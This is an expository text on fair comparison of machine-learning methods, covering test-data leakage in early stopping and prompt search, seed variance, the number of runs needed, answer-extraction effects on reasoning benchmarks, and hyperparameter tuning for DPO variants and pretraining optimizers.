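Researchers can select a model on test data even without a hyperparameter search. Training usually goes through the data many times, and researchers often score the model after each pass (an epoch) and keep the best version. This is called early stopping, and if the scores come from test data, it uses that data to select among dozens of versions of one model.

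Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, measured the effect of using test data to decide when to stop training. They studied methods such as LoRA, which train only a small part of a model as an alternative to full fine-tuning. Many papers on these methods used GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks whose organizers keep the test labels secret and limit how often anyone can submit answers. Researchers therefore often reported scores on the validation data. Several papers on adapters and prompt tuning had also used that data to decide when to stop training, while the LoRA and BitFit papers had used separate sets for stopping and reporting.

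Chen and colleagues split in half the validation data for RTE, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They used either the first half or the second to choose the stopping point, and always reported accuracy on the second. The scores below are averages over 20 runs of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model.

| Method | Stopping point chosen on the other half | Stopping point chosen on the test half | Increase |
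|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.28 | 79.62 | 0.34 |
| BitFit | 66.76 | 68.20 | 1.44 |
| Adapter | 76.55 | 78.42 | 1.87 |
| LoRA | 75.11 | 77.70 | 2.59 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.84 | 67.19 | 9.35 |

All four newer methods gained more than the baseline did from the mistake of choosing the stopping point on the test half. Full fine-tuning led prefix tuning by 21.4 points under proper stopping, but by only 12.4 when the researchers made this mistake. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because they picked each version for its accuracy on the same examples they then reported, so the size of the increase is more informative. It was probably largest for prefix tuning because its results varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The smaller differences between methods are less certain. When the researchers chose the stopping point by the model's loss (a measure of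 its error) instead of its accuracy, full fine-tuning gained nothing and prefix tuning still gained 8.64 points.

They then used a cleaner design to compare the methods on 12 tasks. They trained on 90% of each training set, used the other 10% to decide when to stop, and treated the original validation set as test data. On the four tasks with more than 10,000 training examples, full fine-tuning averaged 91.3, and the other methods ranged from 90.1 to 90.7. On the three tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples, LoRA averaged 70.6 and full fine-tuning 62.7.

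LoRA's lead on small datasets is weaker evidence than it looks. On one of the three tasks, WSC, four of the five methods scored exactly 63.46 in every run, which suggests the models gave the same answer to every question. On COPA, where each question has two choices, full fine-tuning scored 54.7, barely better than the 50 expected from guessing. Full fine-tuning may have had poor settings for such small datasets.

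*On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022) divided its data in the same way and used one stopping rule for all methods. Its own method had an additional hyperparameter, and the researchers used development data to choose among seven values for it. This is legitimate if the final score is computed on different data.

### When the validation labels are worth more as training data

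A comparison can also be unfair if one method relies on validation labels that aren't counted in its data budget. Weak supervision trains a model on cheap, error-prone labels, such as the output of keyword rules, when correct labels from human annotators would cost too much. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found that existing methods depended heavily on correctly labeled validation examples to succeed. Training directly on those examples made much better use of them and mostly eliminated the advantages of the sophisticated methods, even with only five correct examples per class.

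A validation set with five examples for each of two classes has only ten labels. If ten independent trials all have a true accuracy of 80%, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the best score averages about 97%. Scores on so few labels are therefore of little use for selecting settings, although a training algorithm can still learn something from the same ten labels.

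The benchmark in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) compares weak supervision with a baseline trained only on the validation labels. Weak supervision counts as useful only if it does significantly better than that baseline, either on its own or when also trained on the validation labels. This is the right comparison for anyone deciding how to spend a labeling budget, because both methods have access to the same correct labels.

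Ethan Perez and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2021 with few-shot learning, in which a language model gets only a handful of labeled examples. Earlier work had often used many more held-out examples to choose the prompt and hyperparameters. When Perez and colleagues used only the handful of labeled examples to choose them, the model performed slightly better on average than with random choices, and much worse than with choices based on the larger held-out sets. The earlier results had therefore overstated what a model could do with so few labels.

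### Correcting the winner's curse in prompt searches

For language models, a trial often means testing a prompt, which requires no training. Zhang and colleagues developed a correction for such searches, called SIREN. It starts after the search has produced a final shortlist of prompts, and it needs a pool of questions that the search did not use. It then works as follows:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
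2. Score every prompt on one half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
3. Score the prompts on the other half, and average these scores using the weights from step 2.
4. Repeat with other random splits (ten in the main experiments), and average the results.

Within each split, SIREN uses different questions to set the weights and to compute the scores, so a prompt's luck in step 2 doesn't inflate its score in step 3. SIREN also computes a confidence interval by randomly changing how much each question counts. The interval therefore accounts for how the weights could have differed with different questions.

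The researchers tested the correction on mathematics and law questions with 11 models, two search methods and four budgets, making 176 comparisons between tuned and default prompts. The uncorrected approach scored every shortlisted prompt on the whole pool and reported the highest score. In 67 comparisons (38%), this led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had helped, compared with nine for SIREN.

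However, the correct answers in that count came from SIREN's own weighted average, which gives nearly equal weight to good and bad prompts. In one mathematics comparison, the model InternLM scored 24.5% with the default prompt and 25.9% with the best prompt from a random search. The reference value for the weighted average was 20.1%, below the default score, so the uncorrected score counted as wrong for indicating that tuning had helped. But someone who planned to use only the best prompt would have no reason to care about the average of the shortlist.

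An appendix tests each approach more fairly, against the score it is meant to estimate. Both were then right in 165 of the 176 comparisons. The uncorrected score reversed the other 11 (6%) and was only 0.22 points too high on average. The 6% may be an underestimate, because the researchers created the "fresh" data by redrawing questions from the same pool, so a prompt that scored well by luck on the whole pool would keep that advantage in every redraw. The simulations are clearer evidence of the winner's curse because their true accuracies are known.

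A simpler correction is to choose the best prompt on one half of the pool and report its score on the other half. In the appendix test, this method was off by 1.28 points on average and right in only 126 comparisons, partly because each half had fewer questions. The test is somewhat unfair to this method because it treats the full-pool scores as the truth. Even so, the result illustrates how splitting a small pool only once removes the upward bias but makes both the choice and the final score noisier.

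### Choosing by the right criterion

Even a large validation set leads to poor choices if the score used for selection measures the wrong thing. Validation loss, the error measure that training is meant to reduce, is a convenient criterion because it takes little compute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is a good criterion for selecting settings for DPO, a method of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

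They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, with many combinations of the learning rate and β. They then scored the models on 11 benchmarks. Four measured chat quality, with another language model as the judge, and seven were static tests, mostly with fixed answers, on subjects such as science and mathematics. To see how much a bad choice costs, they computed

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

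Regret is 0 for the best combination and 1 for the worst. Choosing by validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. A random choice would average about 0.5 if scores were evenly spread between the best and worst. For the smallest model, the combination with the best validation loss was the worst one for chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between validation loss and performance was only 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for the static benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings.

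Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss itself. For one pair of answers, the DPO loss is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is how much more strongly the trained model prefers the better answer than the reference model does, measured in log probabilities. If $m$ is 20, the loss is 0.60 with a β of 0.01 and 0.37 with a β of 0.04. The model's preferences are the same in both cases, but the second looks better. Still, this doesn't explain everything. When the researchers compared only learning rates at the same β, the rank correlation between validation loss and overall performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

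The choice of settings can matter a great deal. For the model with 4 billion weights, the best and worst combinations were 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which is based on how often one model's answers beat another's. With that gap, the better model should win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO with good settings raised the starting model's score by 176 points, but the worst settings lowered it.

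The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the same model, the average score on static tests was highest at a learning rate of 0.000002, while the chat average was highest at 0.0000004, five times lower. Rankings from different chat benchmarks were fairly similar, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. Correlations among the static tests were much lower (−0.10 to 0.27), partly because those tests measure different abilities. Two judge models gave very similar chat rankings for all but the smallest model, so the agreement among chat benchmarks probably isn't specific to one judge.

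Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some combinations may have come out best by luck. This makes the exact regret figures uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain why validation loss did so badly. Benchmark scores from partly trained models were a much better guide. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking on all benchmarks combined.

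A team that follows this advice and tunes on chat benchmarks has to report its results on different questions from the ones it tuned on, or it will be choosing settings on test data. It also needs a selection criterion that works for every method in the comparison. For example, DPO and SimPO use different loss functions, so choosing each method's settings by its own validation loss could give one method much better settings than the other.

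### Tuning on ten concepts and testing on 500

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tuned each method separately but still had to compromise on the data and the criterion for selecting settings. They compared ways of steering a language model, which means making its answers include a chosen concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Some methods do this by adding a learned direction to the model's internal signals, and most of these can also detect whether a text contains a concept. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four positions inside two models.

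The researchers used a smaller dataset of ten concepts to tune every method that required training. These concepts overlap with the 500 used for evaluation, so some of the evaluation data influenced the choice of settings. The overlap is at most 2% of the evaluation concepts. Even if tuning on them raised a method's score on those ten by 0.5 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 2, its average over all 500 would rise by only 0.01. By comparison, ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, led the next-best internal steering method by 0.30. The overlap could matter more for full fine-tuning, because the researchers evaluated it on only the first 20 concepts to save compute, and some of the tuning concepts may have been among those.

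The selection criterion is a bigger concern. To save computing, Wu and colleagues tuned every method that can detect concepts for detection, then used the same settings for steering. Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. The supervised steering vector, for example, scored 0.912 out of 1 on detection but only 0.026 out of 2 on steering, and might have steered better with settings chosen for steering. The criterion may also have favored ReFT-r1, which is trained jointly for detection and steering, over a method trained only for steering.

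ReFT-r1 has two more hyperparameters than the supervised steering vector, so its listed values give 192 combinations rather than 48. Prompting involved no such hyperparameter search but still had the highest average steering score, 0.894, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1.

The researchers were more careful with the steering factor, which controls how strongly a method pushes toward the concept. For each concept, they tried 14 factors on ten instructions, chose the best factor using five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. Choosing and scoring the factor on the same ten instructions would have given the steering methods a best-of-14 advantage over prompting, which has no factor to choose.

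### A protocol for ample validation data

Whether a validation set is large enough depends on the differences that a team needs to detect. If two trials disagree on a share $d$ of the examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For a real difference of $g$ to be twice the standard error, the team needs about $4d/g^2$ examples. With $d = 0.08$ and a difference of one point, that is $4 \times 0.08 / 0.01^2 = 3{,}200$ examples. With that much data or more, the team can proceed as follows:

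1. Divide the data before the first trial. Besides the training and test sets, it helps to have two validation sets. Rob van der Goot proposed this in 2021, with a separate tuning set for picking among versions of a model during training. The other validation set then remains clean for comparing different designs of the new method.
2. Choose one selection criterion for both methods, as close as possible to the measure that the paper will report. Use the same early-stopping rule for both as well.
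3. Search for both methods within the agreed budgets, and choose each method's settings on the tuning set.
4. Fix the settings, then score both methods on the test set. If the team wants to retrain on the training and validation data combined, it should do so for both methods.
5. Publish the test scores as the result, with the validation scores beside them. If one method drops much further than the other between validation and test, its selection may have relied more on luck.

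If the team changes the new method because of a disappointing test score, the test set has become validation data. The team must then use a new test set or disclose how many versions it tested on the old one.

### A protocol for scarce validation data

When a benchmark's test labels are not public, the team can set aside a tenth of the training data for selecting settings and use the official validation set as the test set, as Chen and colleagues did. This leaves less data for training, but the reduction is the same for both methods.

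With only a few hundred labeled examples, a single split wastes too many of them, so nested cross-validation uses every example as test data once. The team divides the data into five parts, holds one out, runs the whole search on the other four, and scores the chosen settings on the held-out part. It repeats this for each of the other parts and averages the five scores. Each search must also split its four parts into training and validation data. With 20 trials per search, this takes at least 100 training runs for each method, so a shorter search over the most important hyperparameters may be a better use of compute. The five searches may choose different settings, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than one model. Comparing a fixed shortlist of prompts on repeated splits of the labeled examples takes much less compute because no model needs retraining.

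With a few dozen labels, it is usually better not to search for hyperparameters. At 40 examples and 80% accuracy, a single score has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so a search would mostly select settings that scored well by chance. The team can instead take each method's published settings or settings from results on other tasks, fix them before looking at the new labels, and score both methods by cross-validation. If the new method needs some correct labels for selection, the baseline should get the same labels to train on.

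## Ruling out seeds and evaluation settings as the cause of a gain

Scoring the chosen trial on fresh test data removes the effect of luck on the validation set, but the trial may also have had a lucky training seed. If so, its weights really are better than those settings usually produce, and it will do well on any test set. The advantage disappears only when the team retrains the model. After a search, a team should therefore keep each method's winning settings, train both methods several more times with seeds not used in the search, and compare the averages of the new runs. The way the team gets answers out of the trained models also affects the scores and can itself create a gain.

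### How far a seed can move a score

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran two systems that find names of people, places and organizations in text. Ma and Hovy had published a score of 91.21 for their system and claimed a significant improvement over the 90.94 of Lample and colleagues. Reimers and Gurevych ran Ma and Hovy's system with 86 seeds and Lample's with 41, changing only the seed. Ma and Hovy's system never reached 91.21, and its median was 90.64 against 90.81 for Lample's, which reverses the published ranking.

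The gap between the medians was smaller than both standard deviations, which were 0.24 and 0.18 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing one run of each system would rank the worse system higher more than a quarter of the time. Choosing the run with the best validation score didn't help much. For Lample's system, that run scored 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-best validation score reached 91.00.

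Seeds can matter far more when a large pretrained model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks with one set of hyperparameters, varying only the order of the data and the starting weights of the small final layer. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples. It was 0.28 points on SST, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, which has 67,000.

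The best RTE run scored 77.3, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the best run scored 91.4, higher than the published validation scores of three newer models. If that run had included a new method, a paper could have reported a clear gain and credited it to the method.

Part of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer. An average over failed and successful runs describes neither group, so the number of failures and the median are also worth reporting. Dropping failed runs from both methods would favor the less stable method.

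Pretraining losses usually vary much less across seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs. There is no general figure for seed noise, so a team has to measure it on its own task.

### How many runs a difference needs

Suppose each method's score has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and a team trains each method $n$ times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

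$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The team needs roughly $16\,(s/g)^2$ runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $g$ with a two-sided test at the 5% threshold. If this number is very small, the team needs slightly more runs, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| True difference | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 |
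| 1 standard deviation | 17 |
| Half a standard deviation | 64 |

Given the spreads that Dodge and colleagues found, detecting a one-point gain would take three or four runs on SST and about 750 on RTE.

Three runs can be enough if the noise is small. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares language model designs using three seeds for each. A 95% confidence interval from three runs uses a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, so it extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the average. Even so, the paper's smallest listed gap in loss, 0.0153, was significant at $p = 0.0017$.

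A team can sometimes get by with fewer runs by giving both methods the same seeds and testing the difference within each pair. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) does this with four seeds. The gaps between its two main designs were 0.40 to 1.05 perplexity points, the largest standard deviation was 0.08, and every difference had the same sign at all four seeds. Pairing helps only if a seed that gives one method a better result tends to do the same for the other, for instance because both see the data in the same order.

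### A worked example from 20 variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compares plain DPO with 19 modified versions of it, including SimPO. Li used each of the 20 methods to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, using five seeds, and tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. ORPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adds ordinary training on the better answers, had the highest average score.

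| | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five runs (%) | 53.89 | 49.76 |
| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 2.27 |
| Standard deviation squared, divided by 5 | 0.072 | 1.031 |

The difference is 4.1 points, and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.072 + 1.031} = 1.05$. Because the two spreads are so unequal, Li used Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that they are the same. It first computes the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information the runs give about the noise:

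$$\frac{(0.072 + 1.031)^2}{\frac{0.072^2}{4} + \frac{1.031^2}{4}} \approx 4.6$$

For 4.6 degrees of freedom, the 95% multiplier is about 2.65, which gives a margin of error of $2.65 \times 1.05 = 2.8$ points. The confidence interval for ORPO's lead is therefore 1.3 to 6.9 points. Taken alone, this is fairly good evidence that ORPO did better ($p = 0.013$).

But ORPO was the best of 19 variants, and with 19 independent tests there is a 62% chance that at least one gives $p < 0.05$ even if no variant differs from DPO. Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05 / 19 = 0.0026$. At that level, ORPO's interval widens to roughly −2.2 to 10.4, which includes zero. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.23%, was significantly worse.

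Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO, and puts the effect of changing the loss function at about one point.

### What five seeds could have detected

The test was too weak to support that conclusion. If a variant has the same spread as DPO, five runs of each method have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold only when the true gain is nearly 8 points. A true gain of one point would pass about 1% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 150 runs of each method. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect gains of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. At DPO's spread, one point does not equal 0.8 standard deviations, and five runs are far too few to detect either gain reliably, even without the correction. ORPO's measured lead of 4.1 points is about half the gain the design could reliably detect.

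Li found that the training data shuffler ignored the chosen seed and always used its own default. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, yet the results table gives every variant a spread of at least 0.60 points. If the runs reported for those 12 variants were copies, the spread came from something other than the seed, and the p-values don't measure what they appear to.

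After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22. IPO, a DPO variant with a squared-error loss, scored 52.54, 52.16 and 52.01. Every IPO run beat every DPO run, and the mean difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.8. Three runs per method are few, but this is cleaner evidence than the larger table, and it suggests that at least one variant beat plain DPO in this setup.

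DPO's standard deviation in these reruns was 0.75 points, about a third of the earlier 2.27. (Li prints 0.61, which comes from dividing the squared deviations by three. The usual estimate divides by two, and with so few runs the choice matters.)

### Whether the settings caused SimPO's deficit

Li didn't tune the variants and defends this as realistic because many people use default settings. Li says each variant ran with its published defaults, but the listed values are almost identical across methods. All eight algorithms in the main comparison used a learning rate of 0.000001, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all used a β of 0.1.

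That β is far from the 2.0 or 2.5 used in *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method. *SimPO* used γ between 0.3 and 1.6 and searched the learning rate separately for every method it compared. It warns in its appendix that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of careful tuning and so reported weak baselines.

In DPO, β multiplies a difference between whole answers, while in SimPO it multiplies a difference per token, which is much smaller. Let $\Delta$ be the average log probability per token of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The strength with which SimPO pushes a pair of answers further apart is proportional to

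$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta - \gamma}}$$

With a β of 2.5 and a γ of 1.4, which the SimPO paper used for one model, this factor falls from 0.80 at $\Delta = 0$ to 0.25 at $\Delta = 1$, so training mostly leaves well-separated pairs alone. With Li's values of 0.1 and 0.5, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60. Training then keeps widening the gap in pairs the model already ranks correctly, which may well have damaged the model.

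Researchers disagree about how sensitive SimPO is to its hyperparameters. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that results are highly sensitive to β because it controls both the size of the corrections and which pairs receive them. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found SimPO robust to its hyperparameters, but recommends a β of 1.0 to 1.5, at least ten times Li's.

Using the inventors' settings might not have been enough either. *GAW-PO* (2026) took its β and γ from SimPO's official code, but the model did not learn at the official learning rate, so the paper doubled it. Settings that work well on one dataset may not suit another, as Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO itself.

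Some of SimPO's deficit could still come from the method itself. Its inventors found that most methods of this kind lowered GSM8K scores, and that SimPO sometimes did about as well as DPO there or worse. Without a search over β, nobody can tell how much of the 11.5 points is due to the method. The other variants were also untuned, so their null result has the same limit, as the LoRA comparison showed for methods that share a learning rate. Li's experiment compares untuned variants on one model and one kind of data, so it doesn't show which would be best after tuning.

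### Reading the answers differently

With 7 billion weights and the same β, SimPO went from worst to best, and Li presents this as a complete reversal of the ranking with scale. But the size of SimPO's lead depends on answer extraction, the rule a program uses to find the final answer in a model's text. Li's main results use a strict rule that accepts only one format, while an appendix also gives scores under a flexible rule.

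| 7-billion-weight model trained with | Strict rule (%) | Flexible rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.42 | 80.29 |

SimPO scores 2.0 points higher than DPO under the strict rule and 4.0 points lower under the flexible one. The flexible rule evidently marked some of SimPO's correct answers wrong, since the strict rule counted more of them as correct. If both rules err mainly by missing correct answers, the higher of a model's two scores is the more accurate one. Comparing those higher scores, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points.

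For the model with 3 billion weights, even whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. Supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on correct solutions, raised the strict score from 10.69% to 18.04% but lowered the flexible score from 62.93% to 44.28%.

The hyperparameters of the evaluation include extraction, the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest probability. At higher values it picks other tokens more often, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

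Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured these effects on nine small models trained to reason through mathematics problems. They evaluated each model 20 times, changing only the seed used to generate answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 points.

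Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running one model on different computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, but a gap of that size could be chance because each program was run with three seeds on 30 questions.

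### Reasoning gains that shrank on re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models using the same software for all of them, ten seeds on the small benchmarks, and a prompt and temperature suited to each model. The models below were all trained from R1-Distill, which has 1.5 billion weights, using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each cell gives the average and standard deviation across evaluation runs.

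| Model | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the replication found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Its 8.3-point lead on AIME'24 has a standard error of $\sqrt{(4.8^2 + 6.6^2)/10} = 2.6$ points, so random variation in the generated answers probably doesn't explain all of it.

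Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the recent gains fall within the range of R1-Distill's own scores. This is a poor test, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 lies within that range but is 2.6 times its standard error. The lead shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME'25, which is a better reason to doubt it.

Reinforcement learning looked better when it started from base models, which had only been pretrained. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and three models trained from it scored 76.5% to 79.4%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

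The advice to tune the temperature for each model is sound, as long as the team tunes on questions that are not in the benchmark it will report.

### Untrained baselines with understated scores

If a base model's score is too low, any training that teaches it to cope with the evaluation will appear to improve its reasoning. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for this problem. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in the official release or in the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the seven, the paper's score was much lower. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the release or the study had reported for the starting model.

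*Spurious Rewards*, one of the re-evaluated papers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the starting score was 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the re-evaluation. If the trained model's score remains 70.8%, the gain drops from 21.4 points to 6.5.

That last step is uncertain, however, because a better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too. Comparing numbers from two evaluation setups has the same weakness as copying a baseline from another paper. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures instead of running both models under the same conditions. Their evidence shows that the size of the gains is unknown, but it doesn't show that the gains are false.

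*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a response from the Spurious Rewards team, reported that the results held across several prompts, but it also found that the prompt alone can have a large effect. Using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 performance by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, which is close to the gain credited to random rewards.

Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics often also improve on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examines this gain by generating answers from base models and from the same models after training, then scoring each answer with two methods. The first method uses extraction code from public repositories, much of which searches first for an answer inside a box command, the usual way to mark a final result in mathematics. The second uses a single rule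 that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights, the average gain was 22.5 points under the public code and 4.0 under the single rule. About 82% of the gain under the public code therefore came from where the models wrote their answers. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence, but after training, the models put them in the box. When other language models read a sample of the responses instead, the estimated share was 77%.

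Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extraction code to tests it wasn't written for, so the 82% doesn't apply to published scores. The percentage also varies by model. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

### Dividing the final runs between training and evaluation

For a model that generates text, a team can repeat the training, the evaluation or both. If training runs have a standard deviation of $s_t$, repeated evaluations of one model have a standard deviation of $s_e$, and the team evaluates each of $n$ trained models $k$ times, the standard error of the method's average is

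$$\sqrt{\frac{s_t^2}{n} + \frac{s_e^2}{nk}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation of scores is $s_t = 2$ points across training runs and $s_e = 5$ points across evaluations of the same model. Evaluating one trained model 50 times gives a standard error of 2.1 points, nearly all of it from variation between training runs. Evaluating five trained models ten times each takes the same number of evaluations and gives a standard error of 1.1. Extra evaluations take little compute, but you can't tell from them whether a second training run would have scored as well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one unchanged recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show.

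More runs of either kind don't make up for a small benchmark, because a different set of 30 questions might favor the other method. The team should therefore test both methods on the same questions, using several hundred or more where it can. It should also confirm that runs with different seeds end with different losses. This check would have exposed Li's bug before the main experiments. If the team saves every generated answer, anyone who distrusts the extraction rule can rescore both methods without retraining them.

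## Comparing methods when a full search is too expensive

Pretraining a large language model once can take more computing than a full hyperparameter search on a small one. The computing for a run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and larger models are usually trained on more tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 1.2 billion weights takes about 85 times as much computing as one with 130 million. Teams therefore tune small models and use the same settings to train the large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. A comparison at the larger size is then fair only if the transfer works about equally well for both methods.

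Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of optimizers. The usual baseline is AdamW, which *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) calls the standard optimizer for language-model pretraining. At each step, AdamW changes a weight $w$ to

$$w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

The middle term is Adam's correction, with learning rate $\eta$. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. A team that doubles the learning rate therefore also doubles the shrinkage unless it halves $\lambda$.

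AdamW scales the update to each weight separately. Matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and Kron, adjust the update to a layer's weight matrix as a whole. Muon, for example, averages the matrix's recent gradients and rescales the average to be about equally strong in every direction.

### An early case of an undertuned Adam

The LAMB optimizer is Adam with an extra normalization step for each layer. In 2019, its developers wrote that Adam could not match it in pretraining BERT with more than 16,384 examples per batch. Large batches are attractive because many processors can share the work on each one. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) retuned Adam and got better results than LAMB with batches of 65,536. Their model set a speed record for BERT by reaching an F1 score of 90.46 after 7,818 pretraining steps and some fine-tuning.

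Nado and colleagues also retuned Nesterov momentum to match LARS, a similar optimizer, on an image task with a target accuracy of 75.9%. The result depended on the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. When it rose in a straight line, LARS reached a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs and Nesterov momentum reached 75.79%. When it rose along a curve, the medians were 75.69% for LARS and 75.92% for Nesterov momentum. If both optimizers had been compared using the same warm-up, the choice of warm-up would have determined which one scored higher. They didn't claim that either optimizer was better on this task, because more tuning would probably have improved both.

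### Tuning eleven optimizers in three phases

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. Their models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They trained most of them on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, which a 2022 study estimated makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

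In the first phase, they searched one hyperparameter at a time. They began with settings close to those in the paper that introduced each optimizer, tried every value on a list for one hyperparameter, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold. For a model with 300 million weights trained with AdamW, doubling the warm-up to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. They repeated the search for six combinations of model size and amount of data.

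The second phase retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values moved with scale. Wen and colleagues counted settings as near-optimal if their loss was within 0.0064 of the best. If a single value of a hyperparameter appeared among the near-optimal settings in all six combinations, they stopped tuning it. They searched the remaining hyperparameters in six more combinations. Four remained for AdamW (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size) and one for Muon (learning rate).

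For the third phase, they fitted a formula to the best values of each remaining hyperparameter $h$ in the 12 combinations:

$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other four symbols are fitted constants. They used the formula to choose the settings for the models with 1.2 billion weights. To check it, they ran a full one-at-a-time search for AdamW at that size, with the Chinchilla amount of text. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found.

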